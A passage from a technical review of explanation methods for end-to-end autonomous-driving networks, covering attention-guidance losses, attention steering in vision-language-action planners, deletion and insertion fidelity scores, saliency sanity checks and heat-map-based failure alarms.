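The two datasets are tested in different towns under different rules, so only rows with the same number of hours are comparable. With 55 hours of data, the success rate barely rose, and most of the gain came from fewer infractions. The noisy masks contain random blobs that imitate the mistakes a network makes when labelling real photographs. This test matters because real recordings lack the perfect labels a simulator provides.

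The guidance loss helped most when training data were scarce. With four hours of driving data, it raised the success rate from 16 to 65 percent. A network trained with the loss on two kinds of weather drove about as well as one trained without it on four.

The team repeated each driving test three times with different random traffic, which doesn't measure the effect of the training seed that Codevilla and colleagues found. But the gain appears at several dataset sizes, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

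### Why a trained map is weaker evidence

The guided maps outline cars, pedestrians and lane edges, and Porres and colleagues describe them as quite explainable. They are more plausible than an ordinary network's maps. But an ordinary network isn't trained to mark pedestrians, so when its map marks one, that is at least a hint about what the network uses. The guided network is trained to mark pedestrians whether or not they affect its driving.

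Suppose the guided network brakes only because the car ahead is slowing down, and ignores a pedestrian on the crossing. The mask contains the pedestrian, so training still pushes the map to highlight her. The map would look sensible to a viewer, even though the pedestrian would be a spurious region.

Better driving makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The loss may improve driving by teaching the network to recognise road users, much as training it to label objects would, and the network might then use that knowledge in ways the map doesn't show.

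In CIL++, information can also affect the action without appearing in the attention map. Tokens keep their previous content through an attention layer, so a patch of building with no attention in the last layer still contributes to the average from which the network chooses its action. The loss doesn't constrain the first three attention layers, so the token for a car may already contain information about the building. The network also mixes its own car's speed and the route command into the image tokens, and no part of the map represents them. These effects follow from the architecture, but the team reports no test of how much they matter. One test would be to delete marked and unmarked objects from the images and compare networks trained with and without guidance.

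Another method in the same study limits more reliably what the network can use. It multiplies the camera image by a predicted mask, which darkens everything outside the mask, so the network can make little use of the unmarked pixels. The mask still doesn't show which of the marked objects determined the steering. This method succeeded on 66 percent of the routes, compared with 79.3 percent for the attention loss. It also needs a second network to predict the mask while driving, and any pedestrian that network misses disappears from the image.

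To reduce causal confusion, *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) trained a network so that the activations of its last convolutional layer resembled human gaze, recorded during 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. The idea is that an experienced driver looks at the traffic and not at a misleading cue such as a brake light on the dashboard. GABRIL's gain over plain imitation learning was 76 percent larger than that of the next best method.

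Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that such a network would ignore misleading cues if the driver's gaze did not depend on those cues and the network's features could be completely reconstructed from the gaze map. They concede that neither condition holds in practice. Drivers get distracted, and features that contained only the gaze would not be enough to drive with. For example, a driver may look at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green, so the network has to know more than the map contains. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained network will ignore misleading cues.

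### Feature maps that cover different places

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, started from TCP, which drives with one front camera, the car's speed and route information. They guided the network by adding a loss that rewards its feature maps for peaking in different places, without specifying which objects matter.

For each feature map, the method turns the activations into shares that add up to 1, and gives less weight to maps that are weak on average. It then takes the largest share in any map at each position, and the network is trained to maximize the sum of these values. For example, if two equally strong feature maps both have the shares [0.9, 0.1] over two positions, the largest values add up to 1. If the second map has [0.1, 0.9] instead, they add up to 1.8.

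On one set of CARLA routes, the driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9. On the secret routes of the public CARLA Leaderboard, it rose from 58.6, the score of the team's own reproduction of TCP, to 70.7. The car ran fewer red lights on both sets but violated more stop signs on the first. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn say the original network violated fewer stop signs there because it drove so slowly that it often satisfied the simulator's stopping rule by accident.

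They also compared heat maps of both networks with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the share of the boxes' area that the map covered rose from 9 to 30 percent, and it rose similarly in the other three. But the share of the map that fell on the boxes stayed at about 1 or 2 percent. If that share didn't change, the map's total area must have grown about threefold. Its overlap with the road and the pavement also grew a lot. The new map may therefore cover more pedestrians mainly because it marks more of the whole image.

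Mirzaie and Rosenhahn cite another result as evidence that the attention goes to relevant cues. The total brightness of the map correlates positively with the steering signal in their network (0.122 and 0.186 for its two steering outputs) and negatively in TCP (−0.223 and −0.060). But the sign of a steering signal stands for left or right, so the sign of the correlation indicates only which way the car tends to turn when the map is bright. For the first steering output, the correlation was larger in magnitude in TCP.

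The driving score also varies irregularly with the weight of the loss. When the team tried six weights, each ten times smaller than the last, the scores were 42.9, 55.6, 48.2, 44.0, 60.4 and 52.7. Only two of these beat TCP's 53.1. The team chose the weight on the same routes, so these results probably overstate the gain. The Leaderboard result is better evidence, and it supports the loss as a training method. But the claim that more interpretable maps make driving safer rests on comparing a few networks that also differ in other ways.

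### Guidance in vision-language-action models

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* describes a two-model system. In the first model, one copy of the image-processing layers receives images on which a detector has drawn boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and similar objects. Another copy receives the images without the boxes and learns to produce the same features. The first model then predicts the car's path in the image as a list of points. The second model takes those points as text and plans the path.

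On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, the plain model scored 84.8 and the full system 90.4. Much of the gain did not come from guiding where the model attends. Ordinary training on questions about traffic, together with written reasoning, raised the score to 86.4. Replacing the questions with the box training gave 87.1, and adding the image points gave 88.2. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good paths, added the last 2.2 points.

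To check where the second model looks, the team added up the attention inside the detector's boxes and divided it by their total area. This attention mass averaged 0.032 over 1,000 scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.038, and the paper reports a significantly lower average for the untaught model. The standard deviation is larger than the average, so a few scenes with very high values probably raise the average. Both the scenes and the kind of box come from the training data.

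This is still somewhat better evidence than the guided maps of CIL++, because training aligned the image features and did not set the attention weights directly, but it remains a measure of plausibility. The team also found that the score falls gradually as the predicted image points get worse, and takes this to mean that the planner uses the points. Difficult scenes could cause both the worse points and the lower score, though. Feeding the planner deliberately wrong points in an easy scene would separate the two explanations.

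*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the choice of region part of the model's written reasoning. Before planning, the model can describe one object, such as a red traffic light, and select one of 2,040 image patches as its location. The patch's features then become part of the text, which the model continues by writing its plan and path.

To create training labels for FocusDrive, one person marked the object that mattered in 13.1 percent of the NAVSIM training scenes, choosing from objects suggested by a risk calculation and a language model. FocusDrive scored 88.9, compared with 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in words. After reinforcement learning, FocusDrive scored 91.1 and the words-only version scored 90.2.

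Liu and colleagues also ran controls to find the source of the gain. A version that wrote the object's location as ordinary coordinates scored 88.3. A version that selected a patch but received only a learned code for its position, without the patch's visual features, scored 88.6. The visual features added 0.3 points, so most of the improvement came from training the model to name an object and its place.

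None of these controls tests whether the path depends on the selected patch. A simple test would be to replace that patch with one on another vehicle, let the model continue, and measure how far the path moves. Song et al. and Chembu et al. similarly replaced the written reasoning of other driving models and found little effect on the path, so we can't assume that the path depends on the patch.

FocusDrive's training data also contain a possible shortcut. The intended plan was to slow down in 89.2 percent of the marked scenes, so the model could learn to brake whenever it writes about an object, regardless of which object it is. It would then drive more cautiously and perhaps score better, but the marked patch would explain little about the decision.

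*DriveStack-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand-made attention targets. It redraws each scene as a simplified picture that highlights lanes, road users and traffic signals, mostly on a black background. A Kullback-Leibler loss then pulls the model's attention on the photograph towards its own attention on the simplified picture. The target comes from the model, but the picture leaves out everything its designers considered irrelevant. The complete system scored 91.6 on NAVSIM. It also uses a bird's-eye view of the scene, reinforcement learning and a component that picks the best of several paths, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the attention loss.

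### Raising attention on one vehicle

Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, changed the attention in a trained model without changing its weights. The model, Alpamayo-R1, writes a short explanation and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds by random sampling.

In each scene, a detector found the nearest vehicle ahead, and the team identified the image tokens that covered it. They then added a constant λ to those tokens' scores before the softmax. This multiplies those tokens' shares of the attention by e^λ before all the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. At the highest setting, λ = 4, the factor is about 55, so a vehicle that had received 1 percent of the attention would receive about 36 percent. By default, they did this in the last eight of the model's 36 layers.

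To cancel out the randomness, Prasad and colleagues ran each scene with and without the added constant, using the same random seed for both runs. The two paths were identical when λ = 0, so any difference at other values of λ had to come from the change in attention.

Over 50 simulated lane-change scenes, the path shifted steadily further as λ increased. The median shift was below 1 centimetre at λ = 0.5, and the mean shift was about 17 centimetres at λ = 4. The largest sideways deviation within a path averaged 38 centimetres and reached about 140 in some cases. These shifts are small compared with the sampling noise. In three scenes run with five seeds each, paths planned with different seeds were 3.23 metres apart on average, about 30 times the steering effect in those scenes.

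An effect smaller than the random variation can still be real. A consistent 17-centimetre shift in one direction could matter in a narrow lane, whereas random variation largely cancels out over many samples. But the random seed affected individual paths far more than a large increase in attention on the vehicle ahead did. That vehicle could change from faint to very bright on an attention map while the driving stayed almost the same.

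The size of the effect also depends on where the change happens. The team tested this in five scenes at λ = 4.

| Layers with raised attention | Average shift of the path | Average largest sideways shift |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Middle 8 | 9.7 cm | 11.5 cm |
| Last 8 | 16.7 cm | 57.8 cm |
| Last 16 | 42.0 cm | 109.2 cm |
| All 36 | 67.6 cm | 205.5 cm |

When attention was changed in all layers, the path moved sideways by up to 2 metres, more than half the width of a lane. The small shift in the main experiment may therefore partly reflect the choice of layers, and it doesn't show that attention hardly matters in this model. The model may also have already had enough information about the vehicle, so that extra attention added little, even though removing the vehicle might change the path a lot. Published attention maps often average over layers or show only one, but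 this experiment suggests that the same attention weight can have very different effects in different layers.

The results don't yet show that the path responded to the vehicle itself, because the only comparison was with no added attention. Raising the attention on an equally large patch of road, or on another vehicle, might have moved the path just as much. Prasad and colleagues call this comparison the most important missing experiment. The scenes were also synthetic, and the team had to invent the car's past motion, which they made a straight line at constant speed.

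In the scenes where the team could judge the direction of the shift, the path tended to move towards the vehicle that received more attention. Increasing attention to a hazard therefore doesn't necessarily make the model keep away from it, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to use this method for safety.

The model's written explanation did not change in any comparison. This doesn't show that the explanation is robust, because the team checked each calculation and found that the added attention had reached only the part of the model that generates the path, not the part that writes the text. A passenger reading the explanation would have had no sign that the car's planned path had moved, even in the scenes where it moved by more than a metre.

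## Comparisons of explanation methods by score

VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients may produce three different maps of the same frame. Most intervention studies on driving networks test one kind of map on one network, so they give little help in choosing between methods. To compare methods, researchers use numerical scores, most of which aim to measure fidelity (also called faithfulness).

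### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two scores for image classifiers that later comparisons have adopted. For deletion, a tester blanks out pixels from most to least important according to the map and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. For insertion, the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

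The insertion test starts from a blurred image because restoring an oval region to a plain grey canvas creates a sharp edge, and the classifier may mistake the oval for a balloon. Blurring works badly for the deletion test because a good classifier can often guess the missing detail from what is left.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion score favours maps that mark a small region sharply, while the insertion score favours spread-out maps because they bring in useful secondary information early. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, does best on insertion, and the method proposed in the 2022 paper does best on deletion. A sharp VisualBackProp map could therefore rank above a coarse Grad-CAM map on deletion but below it on insertion.

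A deletion score can also depend on the network's initial confidence, as *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) found for maps of pedestrian detectors. Among equally confident detections, the same detector and explanation method still received different scores in different driving domains. A good score in one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence about another.

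### Scoring a steering angle

Removing evidence tends to push a class probability down and keep it there, because the probability lies between 0 and 1 and is usually near 0 for a blank image. A steering angle can move either way when evidence is removed. Suppose a network steers 4 degrees right. The lane line contributes 6 degrees right, the kerb 1 degree right, a parked car 3 degrees left, and the sky nothing. The contributions add up, and the network steers straight ahead when all four regions are blank. Two maps rank the regions differently, and a tester deletes the regions in each map's order.

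| Order of deletion | Intact | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line, car, kerb, sky | 4° | −2° | 1° | 0° | 0° | 3.75° |
| Lane line, kerb, sky, car | 4° | −2° | −3° | −3° | 0° | 5.5° |

(Positive angles are to the right. The average change is the area under the curve of differences from 4 degrees, divided by the four steps.)

The upper order ranks the regions correctly by the size of their effect, while the lower order puts the parked car behind the sky. The lower order still scores better if any change in the angle counts as evidence of fidelity, because the upper order deletes the car early, which undoes half of the change from deleting the lane line. Insertion has a similar problem. Restoring the regions in the upper order gives 0, 6, 3, 4 and 4 degrees. The angle overshoots its final value after one step, so a larger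 area under the curve no longer means a better map.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted the scores to outputs of this kind, called regression outputs. They rank inputs by signed effect, draw a straight line from the original output to the output for the blank input, and measure the area between that line and the curve. In the example, the line passes through 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 degrees. Deleting the strongest push to the right first gives the lower order in the table, with the car now last because it pushes hardest to the left. Its curve lies 3.5 degrees below the line on average. The reverse order gives 4, 7, 7, 6 and 0 degrees, which is 3.5 degrees above the line on average. When effects add up like this, random orders average zero, which is a natural reference point for the score. The score also works on a straight road, where the intact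 and the blank image may both give about 0 degrees.

The method needs maps with both positive and negative values. Integrated Gradients produces both, but VisualBackProp and attention weights do not, and Grad-CAM discards the negative values. Hama and colleagues tested explanation methods on house prices and particle physics data. They found that Kernel SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, ranked inputs best overall, and that Integrated Gradients was nearly as good and much faster. They also show that when inputs interact, a ranking by Shapley value does not always get the best score, so a low score may reflect the interaction rather than a faulty map.

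Hama and colleagues also repeat other researchers' objection that these scores depend only on how a map ranks the inputs. A map that gives the lane line 0.9 and the sky 0.1 scores the same as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, although a viewer would draw different conclusions from the two maps.

Some driving papers use a single deletion step instead of a whole curve. *SPHINX* (2026), which describes a driving policy with heat maps for concepts, masks the hottest regions in a sequence of 13 frames and runs the policy again. The steering changed clearly in the early and middle frames, while masking random regions hardly affected it. Around the eighth frame, all the steering curves met at about −1.0. The paper attributes this to the overall geometry of the scene, but −1 may be the end of the steering scale, in which case the command could go no further and part of a region's influence would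 not show. The random control is useful, but 13 frames are too few to support the paper's claim of strong evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### Pixels against whole objects

Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) used a deletion score to compare four explanation methods for driving networks in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*. Three of the methods rate pixels (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient), and the fourth rates whole objects. The object method masks the box around each vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light in turn, and rates the object by how much the network's prediction changes.

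The three networks take two consecutive images as input. Two of them process each image with a convolutional network, of 18 or 50 layers, and pass the results to a recurrent layer. The third uses convolutions over both time and space. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on BDD-3AA, a set of 500 two-frame clips labeled with whether accelerating, steering left and steering right are each possible, so every prediction consists of three yes-or-no answers. This avoids the difficulties of predicting a continuous steering angle, but the results may not carry over to a network that does so.

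To compare pixels with objects fairly, the team masked the same area for both. If the three top-rated objects cover 23 percent of the image, the pixel method masks its top-rated 23 percent of pixels. The score is the similarity (F1) between the predictions for masked and intact images, added up over masked areas from 1 to 60 percent of the image. Masking every object covers at most 60 percent. Lower scores are better, and the score would be about 59 if masking never changed a prediction.

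| Network | Objects | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, recurrent | 30.94 | 41.10 | 32.01 | 44.27 |
| 50 layers, recurrent | 40.01 | 47.30 | 42.18 | 46.37 |
| Convolutions over time | 33.41 | 38.64 | 38.97 | 39.37 |

The object method came first on all three networks. Integrated Gradients was the best pixel method on the recurrent networks and practically tied with Grad-CAM on the third.

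The object method had an advantage because it ranks objects by masking them, and the score tests the ranking the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this match and treat it as a reason the method suits the task. The ranking is faithful in one sense, since each rating comes from an intervention. But the method's better score mostly confirms that the effects of masking single objects carry over to masking several together.

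The matching of masked areas is also not entirely fair, because objects come in fixed sizes. For each masked area, the team used the images whose object masks covered that much, and fitted a smooth curve. The object scores at 50 percent must come from scenes full of large, close objects, while the pixel scores can use every image. The margin on the smallest network is only 1.07, so this difference in images might account for all of it. Scores for randomly chosen objects would have shown how much of the effect comes from hiding any large box.

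### Scrambling the network's weights

Deletion tests a map against the network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that needs no masking. They replace the trained weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer to the input, and recompute the map at each stage. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomized can't be explaining what the network learned. A second version compares the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a properly trained one.

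Adebayo and colleagues ran these checks on classifiers for photographs, handwritten digits and clothing images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures, so a viewer may mistake the outline of a bird for proof that the network recognised the bird.

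With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values in the map were scrambled almost as soon as the last layers were randomised, but a map of absolute values still showed the bird. The factor (x − x′) in the method's formula makes the image itself visible in the map. On a road image with a black baseline, white lane paint would probably stand out even if the network had random weights. A developer who displays absolute values should therefore also look at the map of a randomised network. Such a comparison would make it easier to interpret the shares of saliency that Mehraban and colleagues measured to the left and right of the lane.

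VisualBackProp's map would stay the same through the first stages of the check, which change only the fully connected layers, because the method ignores those layers. Grad-CAM passes the check, but its averaging can still mark the wrong side of the road, so passing doesn't show that a map is accurate.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both versions of the check to pretrained object detectors, whose task is much closer to driving than classification is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the check's outcome depends on the images and the task. In a photograph with one object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both mark that object because there is little else to mark. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another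 to name the digit. On these tasks, even guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the answer, and its maps differed from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) added that results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

The 2021 objection is convincing, and its experimental design would suit driving. A team could train two networks on the same road scenes, one to follow the lane lines and the other to follow the car ahead, using recordings where the two cues lead to different steering. A useful method should mark different things for the two networks. This would be a stricter test than randomizing the weights, because both networks would be competent and a viewer would find both sets of marks plausible.

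### Heat maps as failure alarms

Some researchers use a program to check whether a heat map is unusual and warn that the driving network may be about to fail. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* compares a PilotNet warning system trained on VisualBackProp maps with one of the same design trained on camera images. For steering angles up to 30 degrees, the system trained on maps caught 42 percent of the errors above 5 degrees, and the one trained on camera images caught 18 percent. Between 60 and 90 degrees, both caught 68 percent. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, so the higher catch rate could come from warning more often.

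Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built an alarm that learns only from normal driving. They used DAVE-2, the first version of PilotNet, in a driving simulator from Udacity. For each frame, SmoothGrad adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their gradients into one map. ThirdEye then turns the map into a number in one of three ways:

- the map's average brightness
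- the average change from the previous map
- the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce maps from normal driving, when it tries to reproduce the current one

The alarm goes off when the highest value in a one-second window exceeds a threshold, which the team set so that 5 percent of windows in normal driving would cause false alarms. They tested the alarm on 349 failures in which the car left the track. Bad weather or darkness caused about a third of these failures, and deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 caused the rest.

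The version based on changes between maps predicted 99 percent of failures, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, but only 44 percent of its warnings were correct. SelfOracle, which applies an autoencoder to the camera images, predicted 86 percent of failures, and 31 percent of its warnings were correct. A 5 percent false alarm rate for one-second windows means about three false alarms a minute in good weather, which no driver would tolerate for long.

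*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye, which Tonella and Stocco had also worked on, with two direct estimates of uncertainty, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and it raises an alarm when their steering angles disagree too much. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with different neurons switched off at random. The table gives averages over 265 failures, with each method at its best threshold. F3 combines the two other measures and gives more weight to catching failures.

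| Alarm | Failures caught | Warnings that were correct | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 94 |

The ensembles' threshold allows a false alarm in one of 1,000 normal windows, or about one every 17 minutes. Five networks needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles because it computes a heat map for every frame. ThirdEye's figures are lower than in the 2022 study partly because Grewal and colleagues changed how they calculated the time windows. They tested one small lane-keeping network in one simulator, but the ensembles are clearly better in that setting.

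Newer planners need other sources of warning, since they output whole paths. *Centaur* (2025) flagged 62.8 percent of a planner's failures with a measure of uncertainty, but switching to a fallback plan whenever uncertainty was high lowered the driving score noticeably. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small monitor on a planner's internal representations of road users, the car itself and the map. With a two-second horizon, the monitor scored 0.833 at telling frames that led to a failure from those that didn't (0.5 is guessing), while a check on whether successive plans agree scored 0.715. The monitor produces no heat map and adds less than 3 percent to the running time.

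ThirdEye's success doesn't show that its maps are faithful. Its average-brightness score doesn't depend on where the bright patches lie. Neither does its score for change, as the formula is printed in the paper, because the average of the signed differences between two maps is the change in average brightness. Moving a bright patch from the lane line to the sky would leave both scores the same. The autoencoder score does depend on position, but it did no better than the change score (both had an F3 of 85). The alarm can apparently work with a quantity that merely behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, which can come from an unfaithful map.

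A faithful map can also fail to give a warning. If a network relies on a shortcut in normal driving, its maps will mark the shortcut there too, and the alarm will classify those maps as normal. When the shortcut later leads the car off the road, the map may look no different.

*WTR-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that predicts a collision probability for each candidate path separately from its attention weights. In one scene, the planner gave a colliding path a probability of 0.84 and identified the right object. It gave another colliding path only 0.20 and linked it to the wrong object. The paper cautions that attention "indicates feature retrieval, not a calibrated collision probability".

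### Human ratings and gaze

Zhang and colleagues also asked five licensed drivers to judge the maps from their 2024 comparison, with at least three drivers assessing each scene. In one task, the drivers saw only the parts of the image that a map marked as most important, with more parts appearing step by step, and decided which of the three actions were possible. The score was the agreement between these answers and the ones they gave for the whole image. The object method scored 74.6 to 75.7 percent, depending on the network, and the best pixel method scored 73.5 to 73.9 percent.

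In the other task, the drivers saw the heat maps and rated how persuasive they were, from 1 to 5.

| Network | Objects | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, recurrent | 4.20 | 3.25 | 3.31 | 3.43 |
| 50 layers, recurrent | 3.52 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.99 |
| Convolutions over time | 3.82 | 3.20 | 3.17 | 3.24 |

The object maps again scored best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that masking a large object changes the prediction more, and that large objects are usually close, and people consider close objects important.

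Among the pixel methods, though, the drivers' ratings did not match fidelity. The drivers rated the plain gradient highest for all three networks, although it had the worst fidelity on two of them. Integrated Gradients had the best fidelity on the recurrent networks but the lowest rating on the 50-layer one. The rating differences are small and come from five people, so they don't prove that drivers prefer unfaithful maps, but a developer who chose a pixel method by these ratings would have picked one of the least faithful.

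Comparing maps with where people look has the same limitation. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) uses similarity to human attention maps to measure plausibility, and measures faithfulness separately with deletion and insertion. One reason to separate them, given by Petsiuk and colleagues, is that a classifier may recognise a car by the road it is on. A correct map will then mark the road, but a comparison with a person's box around the car will count that as a mistake.

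Gaze is also an imperfect guide to what a driving network should use. *Looking at the right stuff* (2019) notes that a person can focus on only one place at a time, while an automated car has no such limit. A driver looking at a cyclist may keep the car in its lane without glancing at the lane lines. A network might use both the cyclist and the lane lines, and a map that marked both would match the driver's gaze less closely than one that marked only the cyclist.
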